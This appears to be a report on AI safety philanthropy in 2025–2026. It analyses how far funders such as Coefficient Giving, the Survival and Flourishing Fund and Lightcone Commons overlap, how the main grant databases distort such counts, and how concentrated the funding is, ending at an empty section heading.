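# Grantee overlap and co-funding between Open Philanthropy and other AI safety funders

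## The main funders of AI safety and four meanings of diversification

AI safety is the research, policy work and training that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing catastrophic harm. AI companies and governments employ some of the people who do this work, but the field's independent nonprofits rely heavily on philanthropic grants. One grantmaker, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), gives far more than any other. A dozen or so smaller funders work alongside it. Their number alone doesn't show whether they make the field less dependent on one institution, because a second grant to an organization may come from the same fortune as the first, rest on the same judgment, or replace money that Coefficient Giving would have given anyway.

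### Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures

Coefficient Giving grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, and Good Ventures, the foundation that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna started in 2011. Good Ventures supplies most of the money, and Coefficient Giving's staff find and investigate the grants. Its communications director wrote in *The story behind our new name* that for most of its history the organization worked mainly as outsourced staff for the foundation. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports, along with malaria, farm animal welfare and housing. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, put its giving to date across all causes at $7 billion.

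When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, it turned its program areas into funds that outside donors can pay into (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It also offers custom "menus" of grants to donors who want to make each decision themselves, or in areas where it thinks a wider mix of funders is especially important. Donors other than Good Ventures provided more than $100 million of its giving in 2024. In 2025 they provided more than $200 million of a total of just over $1 billion, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

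Its AI spending has grown faster than the rest. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reported commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and projected more than $1 billion for 2026. Commitments in August 2026 alone totaled $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. The largest grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

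The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a directory of funders last updated on 1 November by Manifund, itself a small funder, gives a different figure for 2025, $409 million. The gap comes from what each figure covers. Manifund added up two of Coefficient Giving's public grant lists: $324.3 million from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and $85.0 million from the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund. The second fund is only partly about AI; according to *Big news from Open Philanthropy Coefficient Giving today*, the organization's forum post on the renaming, it also pays for work on several kinds of catastrophe at once and for groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The old capacity-building program, which brings people into these fields, now draws on both funds.

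So the $409 million includes some money that has little to do with AI. The $351 million covers only technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, yet it is larger than the total of the AI fund's public list. This is probably because some AI fieldbuilding is in the other fund and some grants never appear on the lists. The published numbers can't be reconciled exactly.

### The other funders

The table gives Manifund's figures for thirteen funders, rounded. Those for 2026 are forecasts, targets or extrapolations.

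| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker for Good Ventures and other donors | $409m | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to very wealthy donors, with some funds of its own | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit, formerly Polaris Ventures | $30m | $100m |
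| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund for work in Europe and Asia | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Grant process, mainly with Jaan Tallinn's money | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | Platform where funders share applications and evaluators | not yet open | $45m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about $15m | $40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation | $10m | $20m |
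| BlueDot Impact | Training organization that also makes small grants | negligible | $11m |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | The German investor Jan Beckers's fund | no figure | about $10m |
| Manifund | Open platform for public proposals | $6m | $8m |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2m (old fund) | $4m |

Taken at face value, these rows imply that Coefficient Giving's share is 72 percent in 2025 and 54 percent in 2026 (own calculation). Using Coefficient Giving's own narrower total of $351 million, the 2025 share is 69 percent. Some money appears in two rows because funders give to one another.

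The apparent fall in 2026 is somewhat doubtful because it rests on the least reliable numbers in the table. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is Manifund's estimate, based on more than $130 million in grants that the foundation was finalizing in June. By November, the foundation had still not published a list of those grants. Longview's $200 million was a target in hiring materials that it has since taken down. Macroscopic's figure is a maximum for all its interests, including animal welfare. Astralis spoke of "mobilizing" about $100 million, which may not mean granting it within the year. Funders also sometimes don't give what they announce. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund concluded that this seems not to have happened.

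SFF's figure is firmer because SFF publishes its recommendations. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has financed it since 2019. Part-time evaluators rank the applicants, and a procedure called the S-process combines their rankings and the funders' preferences into one set of grants. In its main 2026 round, SFF recommended $63.1 million across 115 grants, compared with an advance estimate of $14–28 million. Moskovitz, whose foundation funds Coefficient Giving, joined as a second funder that year, so part of SFF's growth comes from his money.

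### Closures and launches in 2026

The Long-Term Future Fund, the best-known small fund in the field, closed in August 2026. It had made more than 800 grants since opening in 2017, many of them to individuals or to projects that had barely started. It gave $5–6 million a year through 2024, but only $1.2 million in 2025. The managers' announcement, *Closing the LTFF*, gave several reasons. The managers had other work that seemed more valuable to them. Some of the grants the announcement's author most wanted to make, to individuals, companies or projects close to politics, also created legal work and risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. The fund also filled less of a gap than it had in 2017, when few others made AI safety grants, because several funders now run high-volume programs.

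About three-quarters of the remaining money goes to the kinds of projects the old fund supported, mostly through Lightcone Commons and under the old managers' control. The rest seeds the Transformative AI Fund, which has a similar remit. Lowe Lundin is its new full-time head, and its grants are typically $10,000 to $150,000.

Longview is also closing a fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund, which has raised money from more than 2,000 donors since 2022 and granted over $3.5 million. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* explains that a public fund needs sustained attention and that Longview is better at advising major donors. Both closures affect the same group of people, because Giving What We Can, which recommends charities to ordinary donors, had relied on exactly these two funds for its Risks and Resilience Fund since 2023. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience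 Fund* (2026) reports that the organization then approached eight possible replacements and found only one ready for evaluation, a nuclear weapons fund. It plans a wider set of evaluations in early 2027.

Meanwhile larger sources opened:

- Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, launched Lightcone Commons in July. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, expected a first round of $15–25 million; by November the platform expected about $45 million.
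- Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years to the GTR AI Safety Fund in September.
- BlueDot had made 27 tiny grants before 2026, worth about $12,000 in all. By late November 2026 the four programs on BlueDot's *Grants* page had awarded about $11.9 million across 1,473 grants (own calculation).

The year's launches far outweigh its closures in dollars, but fewer people can take part. Habryka asks for funders who see a substantial chance that they will give at least $50,000 in a round, Longview's private funds start at $100,000, and Coefficient Giving looks for partners who give more than $250,000 a year. Someone with $500 can still give through Manifund or the Transformative AI Fund, but Giving What We Can doesn't recommend either.

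From May 2026, Coefficient Giving evaluated applications to its career-transition program jointly with BlueDot but made the final decisions itself. In September, it handed the program to BlueDot, along with a grant to support it. BlueDot already had a three-year, $25.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Applicants now deal with a different organization and different people, but much of the money still comes from Coefficient Giving. Whether this counts as diversification depends on whether the term refers to who spends the money or who provides it.

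### Four things the word can mean

People who call for more diverse AI safety funding may have any of four goals. The first is more original donors, meaning the separate people or foundations whose money the various funds distribute. The second is more teams that judge proposals independently. The third is funding for particular work that the largest funder will not pay for. The fourth is protecting grantees in case that funder leaves.

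An organization's funding can be much more diversified in one sense than in another. Larkfield, an invented example, is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and spends $2 million a year.

Suppose first that Coefficient Giving pays $1.6 million of this and four wealthy families pay $100,000 each, all on Coefficient Giving's advice. Larkfield then has five original donors but only one decision-maker. It does no work that Coefficient Giving dislikes, and if Coefficient Giving loses faith in it, the families will probably stop giving too. This arrangement is plausible. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams, wrote in May 2026 that Coefficient Giving was advising dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give (Muehlhauser, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*).

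Now suppose that Good Ventures pays $1 million through Coefficient Giving, and Moskovitz pays the other $1 million through a separate process whose evaluators judge Larkfield independently. All the money still comes from one fortune. An error by one team would no longer be enough to close Larkfield, but a collapse in the value of Moskovitz's holdings might be. If both teams like the same tests, Larkfield also has no more freedom to do unpopular work than before.

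Say Larkfield then wants $200,000 to campaign for a legal limit on the computing power that companies may use to train a model. Coefficient Giving declines, but the separate evaluators approve the grant. Here the meanings are not fully independent, because work that the largest funder rejects can go ahead only if somebody else has the power to approve it. The campaign does not require a new donor, though, since the money can come from the same fortune. The grant also does little for the rest of Larkfield's budget. If Moskovitz and Coefficient Giving both stopped paying for the tests, Larkfield would still have the campaign but would lose its laboratory.

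An organization can also survive losing a funder without being diversified in any of the other senses. Suppose Coefficient Giving pays the full $2 million, for work it wholly approves of, while Larkfield keeps two years of expenses in the bank and a retired investor has privately promised to take over if needed. This version of Larkfield is the least diversified by every visible measure, but the most likely to survive the loss of its funder. The investor's promise would not appear in any grant database. Conversely, an organization with ten funders can fail within months of losing the largest if the other nine together cover only a twentieth of its costs.

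Which meaning of diversification matters most depends on which risk one is worried about, and grantees may have their own reasons to diversify. When asked why good organizations still have funding gaps, Muehlhauser said that some grantees are trying to diversify and find other money scarcer than Coefficient Giving's. He also listed organizations that would do some good with more money but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's bar, and others that are waiting for a staff member to have time. So when a smaller funder fills a gap, that does not prove the larger one thought badly of the work.

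### Overlap, co-funding, offsetting and deference

A few terms are needed to put evidence to these meanings. *Grantee overlap* is the share of one funder's grantees that another funder also supports within a stated period:

overlap of A with B = (grantees that A and B share) ÷ (all of A's grantees)

The overlap percentage depends on which funder's grantees are the denominator. If a small funder has 50 grantees, a large one has 200, and they share 30, the overlap is 60 percent of the small funder's grantees and 15 percent of the large one's. The percentage also depends on the period measured. An organization with an Open Philanthropy grant from 2019 and an SFF grant from 2026 counts as shared over the full eight years but not in any single year.

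*Co-funding* means that two or more funders pay for the same organization or project in the same period, whether or not they coordinate. Lightcone Commons is an example of coordinated co-funding. Under the rules that Habryka set out, funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to their total budgets, up to the point where one of them would stop. For example, if two funders have equal budgets, and one is willing to give a project up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000, each pays half of the first $100,000 and the second pays the last $50,000.

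The first of these funders would have given $100,000 alone but gives $50,000 when another funder also gives. Reducing a grant because another funder has given is called *offsetting*, or "funging" (from "fungible") among grantmakers. It affects a gift's *counterfactual effect*, the difference the gift makes compared with what would have happened without it. If a donor sends Larkfield $200,000 and Coefficient Giving responds by cutting its planned grant by $200,000, Larkfield's budget does not change. The donor has in effect funded whatever Coefficient Giving does with the money it saved. If Coefficient Giving instead cuts its grant by $50,000, Larkfield's budget grows by $150,000.

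*Deference* means relying on another funder's judgment to decide on a grant instead of investigating it oneself. This saves a lot of work. In Habryka's guidance on the closely related choice of trusting a hired evaluator, a funder needs about 10 hours to find evaluators worth following, but about 50 to read the applications, question the organizations and build a portfolio directly. Deference is also hard to detect from outside. If each of Larkfield's four families had spent the 50 hours and reached the same conclusion as Coefficient Giving, the grant records would be the same.

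## Grant databases and their gaps

Measuring overlap or co-funding requires only a list of who paid whom, how much and when. No complete list exists for AI safety, and the several partial ones have gaps large enough to change the result.

### Trace and other compilations

The broadest database is Trace, which Manifund launched in August 2026. At launch it covered $2.8 billion in over 4,500 grants from 700 funders to 1,800 recipients, going back to 2003, according to the launch post, *Announcing Trace*. By 1 November, Manifund reported $3.5 billion and more than 4,900 grants from over 800 funders, with the earliest dated grants in 2007. So someone who repeated an August analysis in November could get a different result even if no funder had changed its behavior.

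A record in Trace links a funder to a recipient, with an amount, a cause area and usually a date. Scripts collect most of the records from other people's lists. In late August, Manifund listed 23 sources in use and two it planned to add, including Lightcone Commons. Manifund enters a labeled rough estimate where a funder publishes nothing. AI assigns most of the cause areas, and Manifund warns that some may be wrong. Accurate cause areas matter because the scripts also import grants for unrelated causes, such as animal welfare, from funders that publish all their grants together. Unless these grants are filtered out, a count of AI safety overlap will include shared animal charities.

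One of Trace's sources is the Donations List Website, which Vipul Naik began building in 2017. It has a page for each donor, each recipient and each donor-recipient pair. In *Donations List Website*, Issa Rice described using it to look for organizations that took grants from Open Philanthropy and donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which would indicate indirect support. A page comparing two donors' recipients, which an overlap analysis needs, was still only an idea. Naik and Rice had no fixed schedule for updating the data, and Naik asked Manifund to warn Trace's users that the data is preliminary and not completely vetted.

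Compilations that rely on scripts can also fail without warning. A user who filtered another such site, the *EA Grants Database*, for Coefficient Giving found no grants after September, although the funder's pages listed newer ones. The site's creator fixed this after the user pointed it out.

### What funders publish themselves

Coefficient Giving keeps a separate grant list for each of its funds. According to its *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, the lists contain the vast majority of its grants, and entries typically appear within a few months. It delays some entries until the grantee has made its own announcement, and some entries cover several similar grants. It leaves out a grant when publicity could endanger the grantee or make the work much less effective, especially in sensitive political or legal settings. Policy work is therefore probably more likely to be missing than laboratory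 research. From 2012 to mid-2025, the organization also wrote a short summary of most grants. Newer entries lack one, so it's harder to tell which project inside a large institution got the money.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has a more detailed page for each round since 2019. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists the original donor, the organization, the amounts recommended by different groups of evaluators, the charity that will receive the money, and the purpose. These amounts are recommendations, not payments. SFF also makes Speculation Grants, which about 40 people can approve quickly before the full evaluation. SFF normally deducts a Speculation Grant from the later recommendation, but if the grant was larger, it replaces the recommendation. For example, the Center for AI Safety has a recommendation of $289,000 and a Speculation Grant of $433,911,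 so the amount to count is $433,911.

The database of EA Funds, which housed the Long-Term Future Fund, lists the fund, grantee, amount and a project summary for each grant. EA Funds introduced it to replace written reports of fund managers' reasons, which took too much of the managers' time. The database contains only public grants. It has 700 from the Long-Term Future Fund, worth $30.6 million, while EA Funds' payout chart has 823, worth $35.5 million. Requests for privacy may explain part of the difference. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that 52 of the fund's 327 grantees between January 2022 and April 2023 had asked for their grants not to be reported publicly. The database and the chart agree exactly for 2025, so the missing grants are from other years.

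Manifund's records are unusually open. It gives people called regrantors a budget to spend as they see fit, and its *Where regrantors give* lists the date, regrantor, project and amount for each of their 331 grants, often with the reasoning. Grants listed under "2025" may date from 2026, because that cycle runs from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Forethought, a research group, tops the 2025 ranking with $365,000, all of which it got in February 2026. Five regrantors decided separately to contribute to that total, which all counts as funding from Manifund.

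The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and also makes grants, published its list of 2025 grants only in July 2026, so an analyst using FLI's list in the first half of 2026 would have found no grants for 2025. The list has eight grants totaling $7.08 million, the largest being $2.3 million to the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment.

### US tax filings

Most tax-exempt organizations in the United States must file a Form 990 with the IRS every year. A funder's form lists the organizations it paid and the amounts. A charity's form shows its total contributions, but the public version usually omits donors' names. ProPublica, a news organization, publishes data from forms processed since 2012. The forms are slow to appear and don't cover individual donors or most foreign funders.

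Grant databases can also hide the original donor. Grantable's *Far Ai Inc* collects funders' filings that mention FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit in California. The filings total $31.5 million from 14 funders between 2022 and 2025. About 81 percent of the money came from two institutions, National Philanthropic Trust and Silicon Valley Community Foundation (own calculation). Both manage donor-advised funds, in which a donor recommends gifts but the institution is listed as the giver. Good Ventures is listed under its own name for only $1.4 million. Counting the two institutions as ordinary funders makes overlap look larger, because they share grantees with almost every other funder, while excluding them makes it look smaller by leaving out the donors who used them.

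### Errors that make overlap look smaller

The most obvious problem is unpublished grants. On 1 November 2026, Coefficient Giving's public list still lacked its $160 million grant to Resolution, its grant of more than $70 million to the technical lab Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. An organization with two funders appears to have only one if either funder's grant is missing. Resolution is an exception, because *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* names Coefficient Giving as the organization's sole funder to start. Since Resolution isn't a shared grantee, omitting it makes the share of Coefficient Giving's grantees that other funders also support look very slightly larger.

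Data for the most recent period is the least complete because some grants are entered late. In the second half of October, EA Funds added seven Long-Term Future Fund grants from the first quarter of 2026, which raised the year's total in its database from $0.3 million to $0.69 million. A drop in overlap in the last year of a series may therefore be due entirely to late entries. Dates in existing entries also seem to change. The 2025 total for Coefficient Giving's Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks in September, and Manifund suspects that Coefficient Giving re-dated or reclassified some grants. Moving a grant between years can raise or lower the overlap in either year.

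Lump estimates list no recipient, so they can't be matched to another funder's grants. Trace attributes $47 million to the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund but itemizes only 9 percent of it. The fund has made more than 150 grants, and Trace has 49 records for it, so the recipients of at least 100 grants are unknown. The recorded grants are also not a random sample, because many probably went through Manifund's platform, where other donors can see and support the same proposals.

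Pooled programs cause a similar problem. The UK AI Security Institute has announced the first 60 grantees of its Alignment Project, which has £27 million from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropists. The backers include Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, but there are no published amounts for each funder, so outsiders can't tell how much of any grant came from either of them.

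Name changes also make overlap hard to measure. Resolution was briefly called Sequent. SFF's 2025 page lists $1,014,000 for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS), but the charity that receives the money is called Principles of Intelligence. MATS, a training program for researchers, appears in the 2023 records as "SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program", with a separate row for "MATS London Ltd", and in the 2025 records as "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Research". A search for identical names will treat these as different grantees and miss the overlap. When a funder changes its name, the data can show false overlap. If they list Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving as two funders, every grantee that stayed with the organization appears to have two.

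Merging names too freely is also a mistake. Resolution's founders came from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, another research group, according to Built In Charlotte's *Resolution*. Merging Timaeus with Resolution would wrongly assign Timaeus's older grants to Resolution.

### Multi-year grants

Grant databases usually list a multi-year grant as one entry with one date, which makes overlap between funders look smaller when it is counted year by year. Coefficient Giving recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. If SFF supports Epoch in the second year, a year-by-year count will show no co-funding, even though Epoch is spending both funders' money.

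Accounting rules also concentrate multi-year grants in a single year of revenue. Under the accrual accounting that most large US charities use, a charity records an unconditional promise in full in the year the funder makes it. Suppose that in December 2024 a funder promises Larkfield, an invented charity, its whole budget of $2 million a year for three years. Larkfield's revenue from the grant is $6 million in 2024 and zero in 2025 and 2026. The funder seems to have stopped giving after 2024, though it pays for all of Larkfield's work throughout the grant. A charity records conditional money, such as the $52 million of Resolution's grant that is tied to hiring and computing needs, only when it meets the condition.

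FAR.AI had revenue of $24.3 million in 2024 but expenses of only $8.6 million, according to a copy of its ProPublica page in Longterm Wiki's *Far Ai Inc*. It ended the year with net assets of $22.5 million, enough for about two and a half years at that rate of spending (own calculation). A multi-year grant is the likely explanation for the gap between revenue and expenses, but this is unproven because the summary doesn't break the revenue down by grant.

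The funders' figures don't match either. Grantable lists only $8.2 million in grants to FAR.AI for 2024 (own calculation), but FAR.AI reported $23.3 million in contributions that year. Most of the difference is probably a single $14.4 million payment from National Philanthropic Trust, which Grantable places in 2025. Organizations' tax years end in different months, so a funder and a grantee can correctly report the same payment under different years.

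Grant amounts matter as much as dates. In January 2026, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) named five principal supporters for its 2025 commitments, among them Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF. A count of funders would put FAR.AI among the most diversified organizations in the field. However, Coefficient Giving's own record, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* (2026), shows a grant of $28,675,000 in September 2025. If the announcement includes that grant, as it presumably does, Coefficient Giving supplied up to 96 percent of the money (own calculation).

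### Errors that make overlap look larger

A pass-through grant goes to an organization that gives the money on to others. In its second round of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) recommended $564,000 of Tallinn's money for the Long-Term Future Fund. Adding this to the Long-Term Future Fund's own grants counts the same dollars twice. A project with grants from both SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund also appears to have two separate sources of money, though some of the second grant may be Tallinn's too.

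The same 2023 page has a still clearer example in FAR.AI's row, which lists $472,577 from Tallinn through Lightspeed Grants and $404,000 from Tallinn through SFF. Tallinn was also the largest donor to Lightspeed, which ran at the same time with different evaluators.

Compilations can also introduce duplicates when they combine overlapping sources. Trace draws on both SFF's pages and Tallinn's list of donations, and on both FLI's grant list and its tax filings. FLI was also a funder in SFF's 2023 round, in which The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, was recommended for $365,000 from FLI and $11,000 from Tallinn. Anyone who credits both amounts to SFF and then adds FLI's own records will count FLI's $365,000 twice.

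Recommendations that never become payments also inflate the figure. SFF reduced its total for the main 2026 round by about $1.4 million within two weeks of announcing it. On 3 October it withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, an independent researcher, because of his public statements. An early copy of the page therefore lists one grantee too many, but the corrected page no longer shows a Speculation Grant that SFF had already paid him.

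Matching pledges are a larger source of uncertainty. SFF pays them only if the organization raises money elsewhere by a deadline. They made up $9.7 million of the $34.3 million SFF recommended in 2025, or 28 percent (own calculation). SFF recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI, of which $1,392,000 depended on MIRI raising the same amount from others by the end of the year. Counting an unclaimed pledge as a grant overstates SFF's support, and it wrongly lists SFF as a funder if the pledge was all SFF recommended for the organization.

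### Fiscal sponsors

A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives and manages money for a project that lacks its own charitable status. Sponsors can make the overlap between funders look larger or smaller than it is, and these errors don't reliably cancel out.

Overlap looks larger than it is when two funders support different projects under the same sponsor. SFF's 2025 page lists Ashgro, a sponsor for AI safety projects, as a receiving charity in eight recommendations for seven projects. An analyst who matches grants by receiving charity would count all seven projects as one grantee, and any other funder of an Ashgro project would seem to share that grantee with SFF.

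Overlap looks smaller than it is when one funder's record names a project and another's names the project's sponsor. In 2023, SFF's money for Timaeus went to Ashgro, its sponsor, while Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* records a grant of $1,557,000 to Timaeus Research. Matching the legal recipients would miss that both funders had supported the same group. A single funder can also list the same project under different recipients. Open Philanthropy recorded one grant for the University of California, Berkeley's InterACT Lab under the university and another under the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

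Tax filings can also make a grantee's own money look like a grant from another funder. FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* explains that the organization operated under a sponsor, Players Philanthropy Fund, for most of 2022 before becoming a separate corporation. Grantable lists a $300,000 grant from that sponsor to FAR.AI in the same year, which was quite possibly FAR.AI's own money moving to the new corporation.

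### How to run an overlap analysis

1. Choose the funders and a period of at least three years, and decide whether "funder" means the original donor or the team that chooses the grants. Save a dated copy of every list.
2. Download Trace's records as a starting point, but replace the rows for the chosen funders with the funders' own lists. Search grantees' announcements for large grants that are missing.
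3. Give each project one name, with its former names and fiscal sponsors beside it. Match projects, not receiving charities, and check doubtful matches by hand.
4. Remove duplicates. Put pass-through grants, unclaimed pledges and withdrawn recommendations in a separate list, but keep any advance payments that went through.
5. Spread each multi-year grant over the years it covers. If the term is unknown, report overlap only for the whole period.
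6. Calculate the overlap in both directions, and give each funder's share of the money beside the count. Mark the latest year as provisional.
7. Work out how far unnamed grantees could move the result. If a funder has *n* named grantees, *s* of them shared, and *u* more whose names are unknown, the true overlap lies between *s* ÷ (*n* + *u*) and (*s* + *u*) ÷ (*n* + *u*). With 50 named grantees, 30 of them shared, the overlap seems to be 60 percent. If there are 20 more without names, it could be anything from 43 to 71 percent.

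## Where the smaller funds get their money

Even incomplete records allow a first estimate of how concentrated AI safety funding is. A useful measure is the *effective number of funders*. To get it, square each funder's share of the total, add up the squares, and divide one by the result:

effective number = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

If four funders each give a quarter of the money, each squared share is 0.0625, the squares add up to 0.25, and the effective number is four. If one gives 97 percent and the other three give 1 percent each, the effective number is 1.06.

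The measured overlap depends on whether "funder" means the fund that picks the grants or the person whose money it spends. Counting by fund is easier because Manifund's directory already lists giving that way.

### Concentration by fund

Manifund's figures give an effective number of 1.85 for 2025 and 3.03 for 2026. The other rows of the table show the results if some of the less certain figures are wrong. All the percentages and effective numbers are this report's own calculations.

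| Case | Coefficient Giving's share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 72% | 1.85 |
| 2025, using Coefficient Giving's narrower total of $351m | 69% | 2.00 |
| 2026, as forecast | 54% | 3.03 |
| 2026, with the OpenAI Foundation at $130m | 58% | 2.76 |
| 2026, without the OpenAI Foundation | 62% | 2.40 |
| 2026, without the OpenAI Foundation and with lower figures for three other funders | 74% | 1.80 |

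About half of the apparent increase depends on the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million. According to Manifund, the news outlet Inside Philanthropy reported in September that the foundation had disbursed nearly $200 million across all its programs, which include curing diseases, and had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements. So $250 million for AI safety in 2026 looks high as a figure for cash paid out, but is more plausible as a figure for agreements signed.

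The last row is deliberately pessimistic. It keeps Longview and Macroscopic at their 2025 levels and counts only the $60 million Astralis had mobilized by August. On those assumptions, the field is slightly more concentrated in 2026 than in 2025. This case is unlikely because Longview expects a "substantially bigger" year, but nothing published so far rules it out.

The $1 billion figure for Coefficient Giving could also be too high. By mid-October, its two public lists included $287 million in grants for 2026, and the three large grants known to be missing from them add about $240 million. Manifund describes the $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks, which may include biosecurity. If Coefficient Giving's AI giving were $800 million, the effective number would be 3.5 (own calculation).

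New small funds hardly change the effective number. The GTR AI Safety Fund's $10 million raises the 2026 figure from 3.00 to 3.03. In 2025, when Coefficient Giving had 72 percent, the figure could not have exceeded 1.92 even if thousands of tiny donors had supplied the rest (own calculations). The measure is therefore a poor guide to whether a small fund is useful, since a $200,000 grant for work that nobody else will support may matter a great deal to the field and still leave the effective number unchanged.

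### The donors behind SFF and Lightcone Commons

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), an alternative to Coefficient Giving, grew in 2026 because of money from Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation already pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants. SFF's recommendations rose from $34.3 million in 2025 to $63.1 million in the 2026 Main Round. Moskovitz supplied $29.03 million of that round, or 46 percent (own calculation), which accounts for the whole increase. Jaan Tallinn, the only funder in 2025, supplied the other $34.10 million. His total for 2026 may still end up higher than in 2025, because at the start of November SFF had yet to announce three smaller rounds, worth an estimated $6–12 million.

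Moskovitz seems to have joined the round late. The Survival and Flourishing Fund named Tallinn as the round's funder in its call for applications and listed his priorities, which include restrictions on AI such as liability laws, speed limits and off-switches. Many applicants therefore probably wrote their proposals for Tallinn without knowing that Moskovitz would provide nearly half the money.

Manifund calls this the first SFF round with more than one funder, but that is a mistake, because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) took part alongside Tallinn in the second round of 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund listed four grants from FLI:

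- $769,000 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience
- $365,000 for The Future Society
- $252,000 for the Oxford China Policy Lab
- $162,000 for AI Impacts

They total $1.55 million, about 17 percent of the $9.16 million that SFF's own process recommended in that round (own calculations). Tallinn was again the sole funder in 2024 (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024) and in 2025. Moskovitz is therefore the first additional funder since 2023, and a much larger one than FLI.

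The same two men were the largest named donors to Lightcone Commons. Habryka's launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, gave a tentative list for the first round:

| Funder | Tentative amount |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10m, if others gave $10m |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5m |
| First anonymous donor | at least $3m |
| Second anonymous donor | at least $2m |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $2m |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | about $2m |
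| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | about $200,000 |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | about $100,000 |

The amounts add up to $24.3 million, 62 percent of it from Tallinn and Moskovitz. The effective number of funders is about 4.0, compared with 2.0 for SFF's 2026 round (own calculations). Tallinn's condition made Moskovitz's money more important than its size suggests. The other funders on the list had offered about $9.3 million, slightly less than the $10 million Tallinn required. The anonymous donors' amounts were minimums, so the actual total may have been higher.

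By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had chosen the first round's grants and published a report on them. One recipient, the prediction-market company Manifold Markets, had already announced that the funders were giving it $275,000. The round grew to an expected $45 million, so the July list covers only a little over half of it. The July amounts are best read as intentions, and the final split may be quite different.

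The two funds on the list also get their money from other donors. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45 percent of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022 and matched small donors' gifts to it in 2023, and SFF had directed some of Tallinn's money there too. So some of the $2 million that the Long-Term Future Fund brought to Lightcone Commons may have come from the two donors at the top of the list. Lightcone Commons has since added another way to apply. According to its *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, applicants to that fund, which the research organization Ought sponsors, also enter the platform's standard round.

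### Coefficient Giving's money in other funds, and other donors' money in Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving's money also reaches people through BlueDot. BlueDot's chief executive said in September 2026 that it had raised $71 million in all. Coefficient Giving's three-year, $25.6 million general support grant is 36 percent of that total (own calculation).

BlueDot can spend general support on courses, salaries or grants, so it is impossible to say how much of any particular BlueDot grant came from Coefficient Giving. Spread evenly, the $25.6 million comes to about $8.5 million a year, while BlueDot is on course to give away about $11 million in 2026. BlueDot could have paid for most of its grants with Coefficient Giving's money, or for none of them. Someone who receives $20,000 from BlueDot has a grant from a separate organization, but the money may still have come from Coefficient Giving.

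Coefficient Giving also directs other donors' money, and on a larger scale. In 2025 it directed more than $200 million for donors other than Good Ventures, though that total covers all its causes, including global health. For comparison, all the other funders in Manifund's table together gave about $157 million to AI safety that year (own calculation). In October 2026 Coefficient Giving appointed Joe Huston to head its philanthropic advisory work and oversee its expansion, so this part of its giving will probably keep growing.

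Coefficient Giving hasn't published how much of the $200 million went to AI. This is the most important missing figure for counting original donors.

### Funds with separate donors

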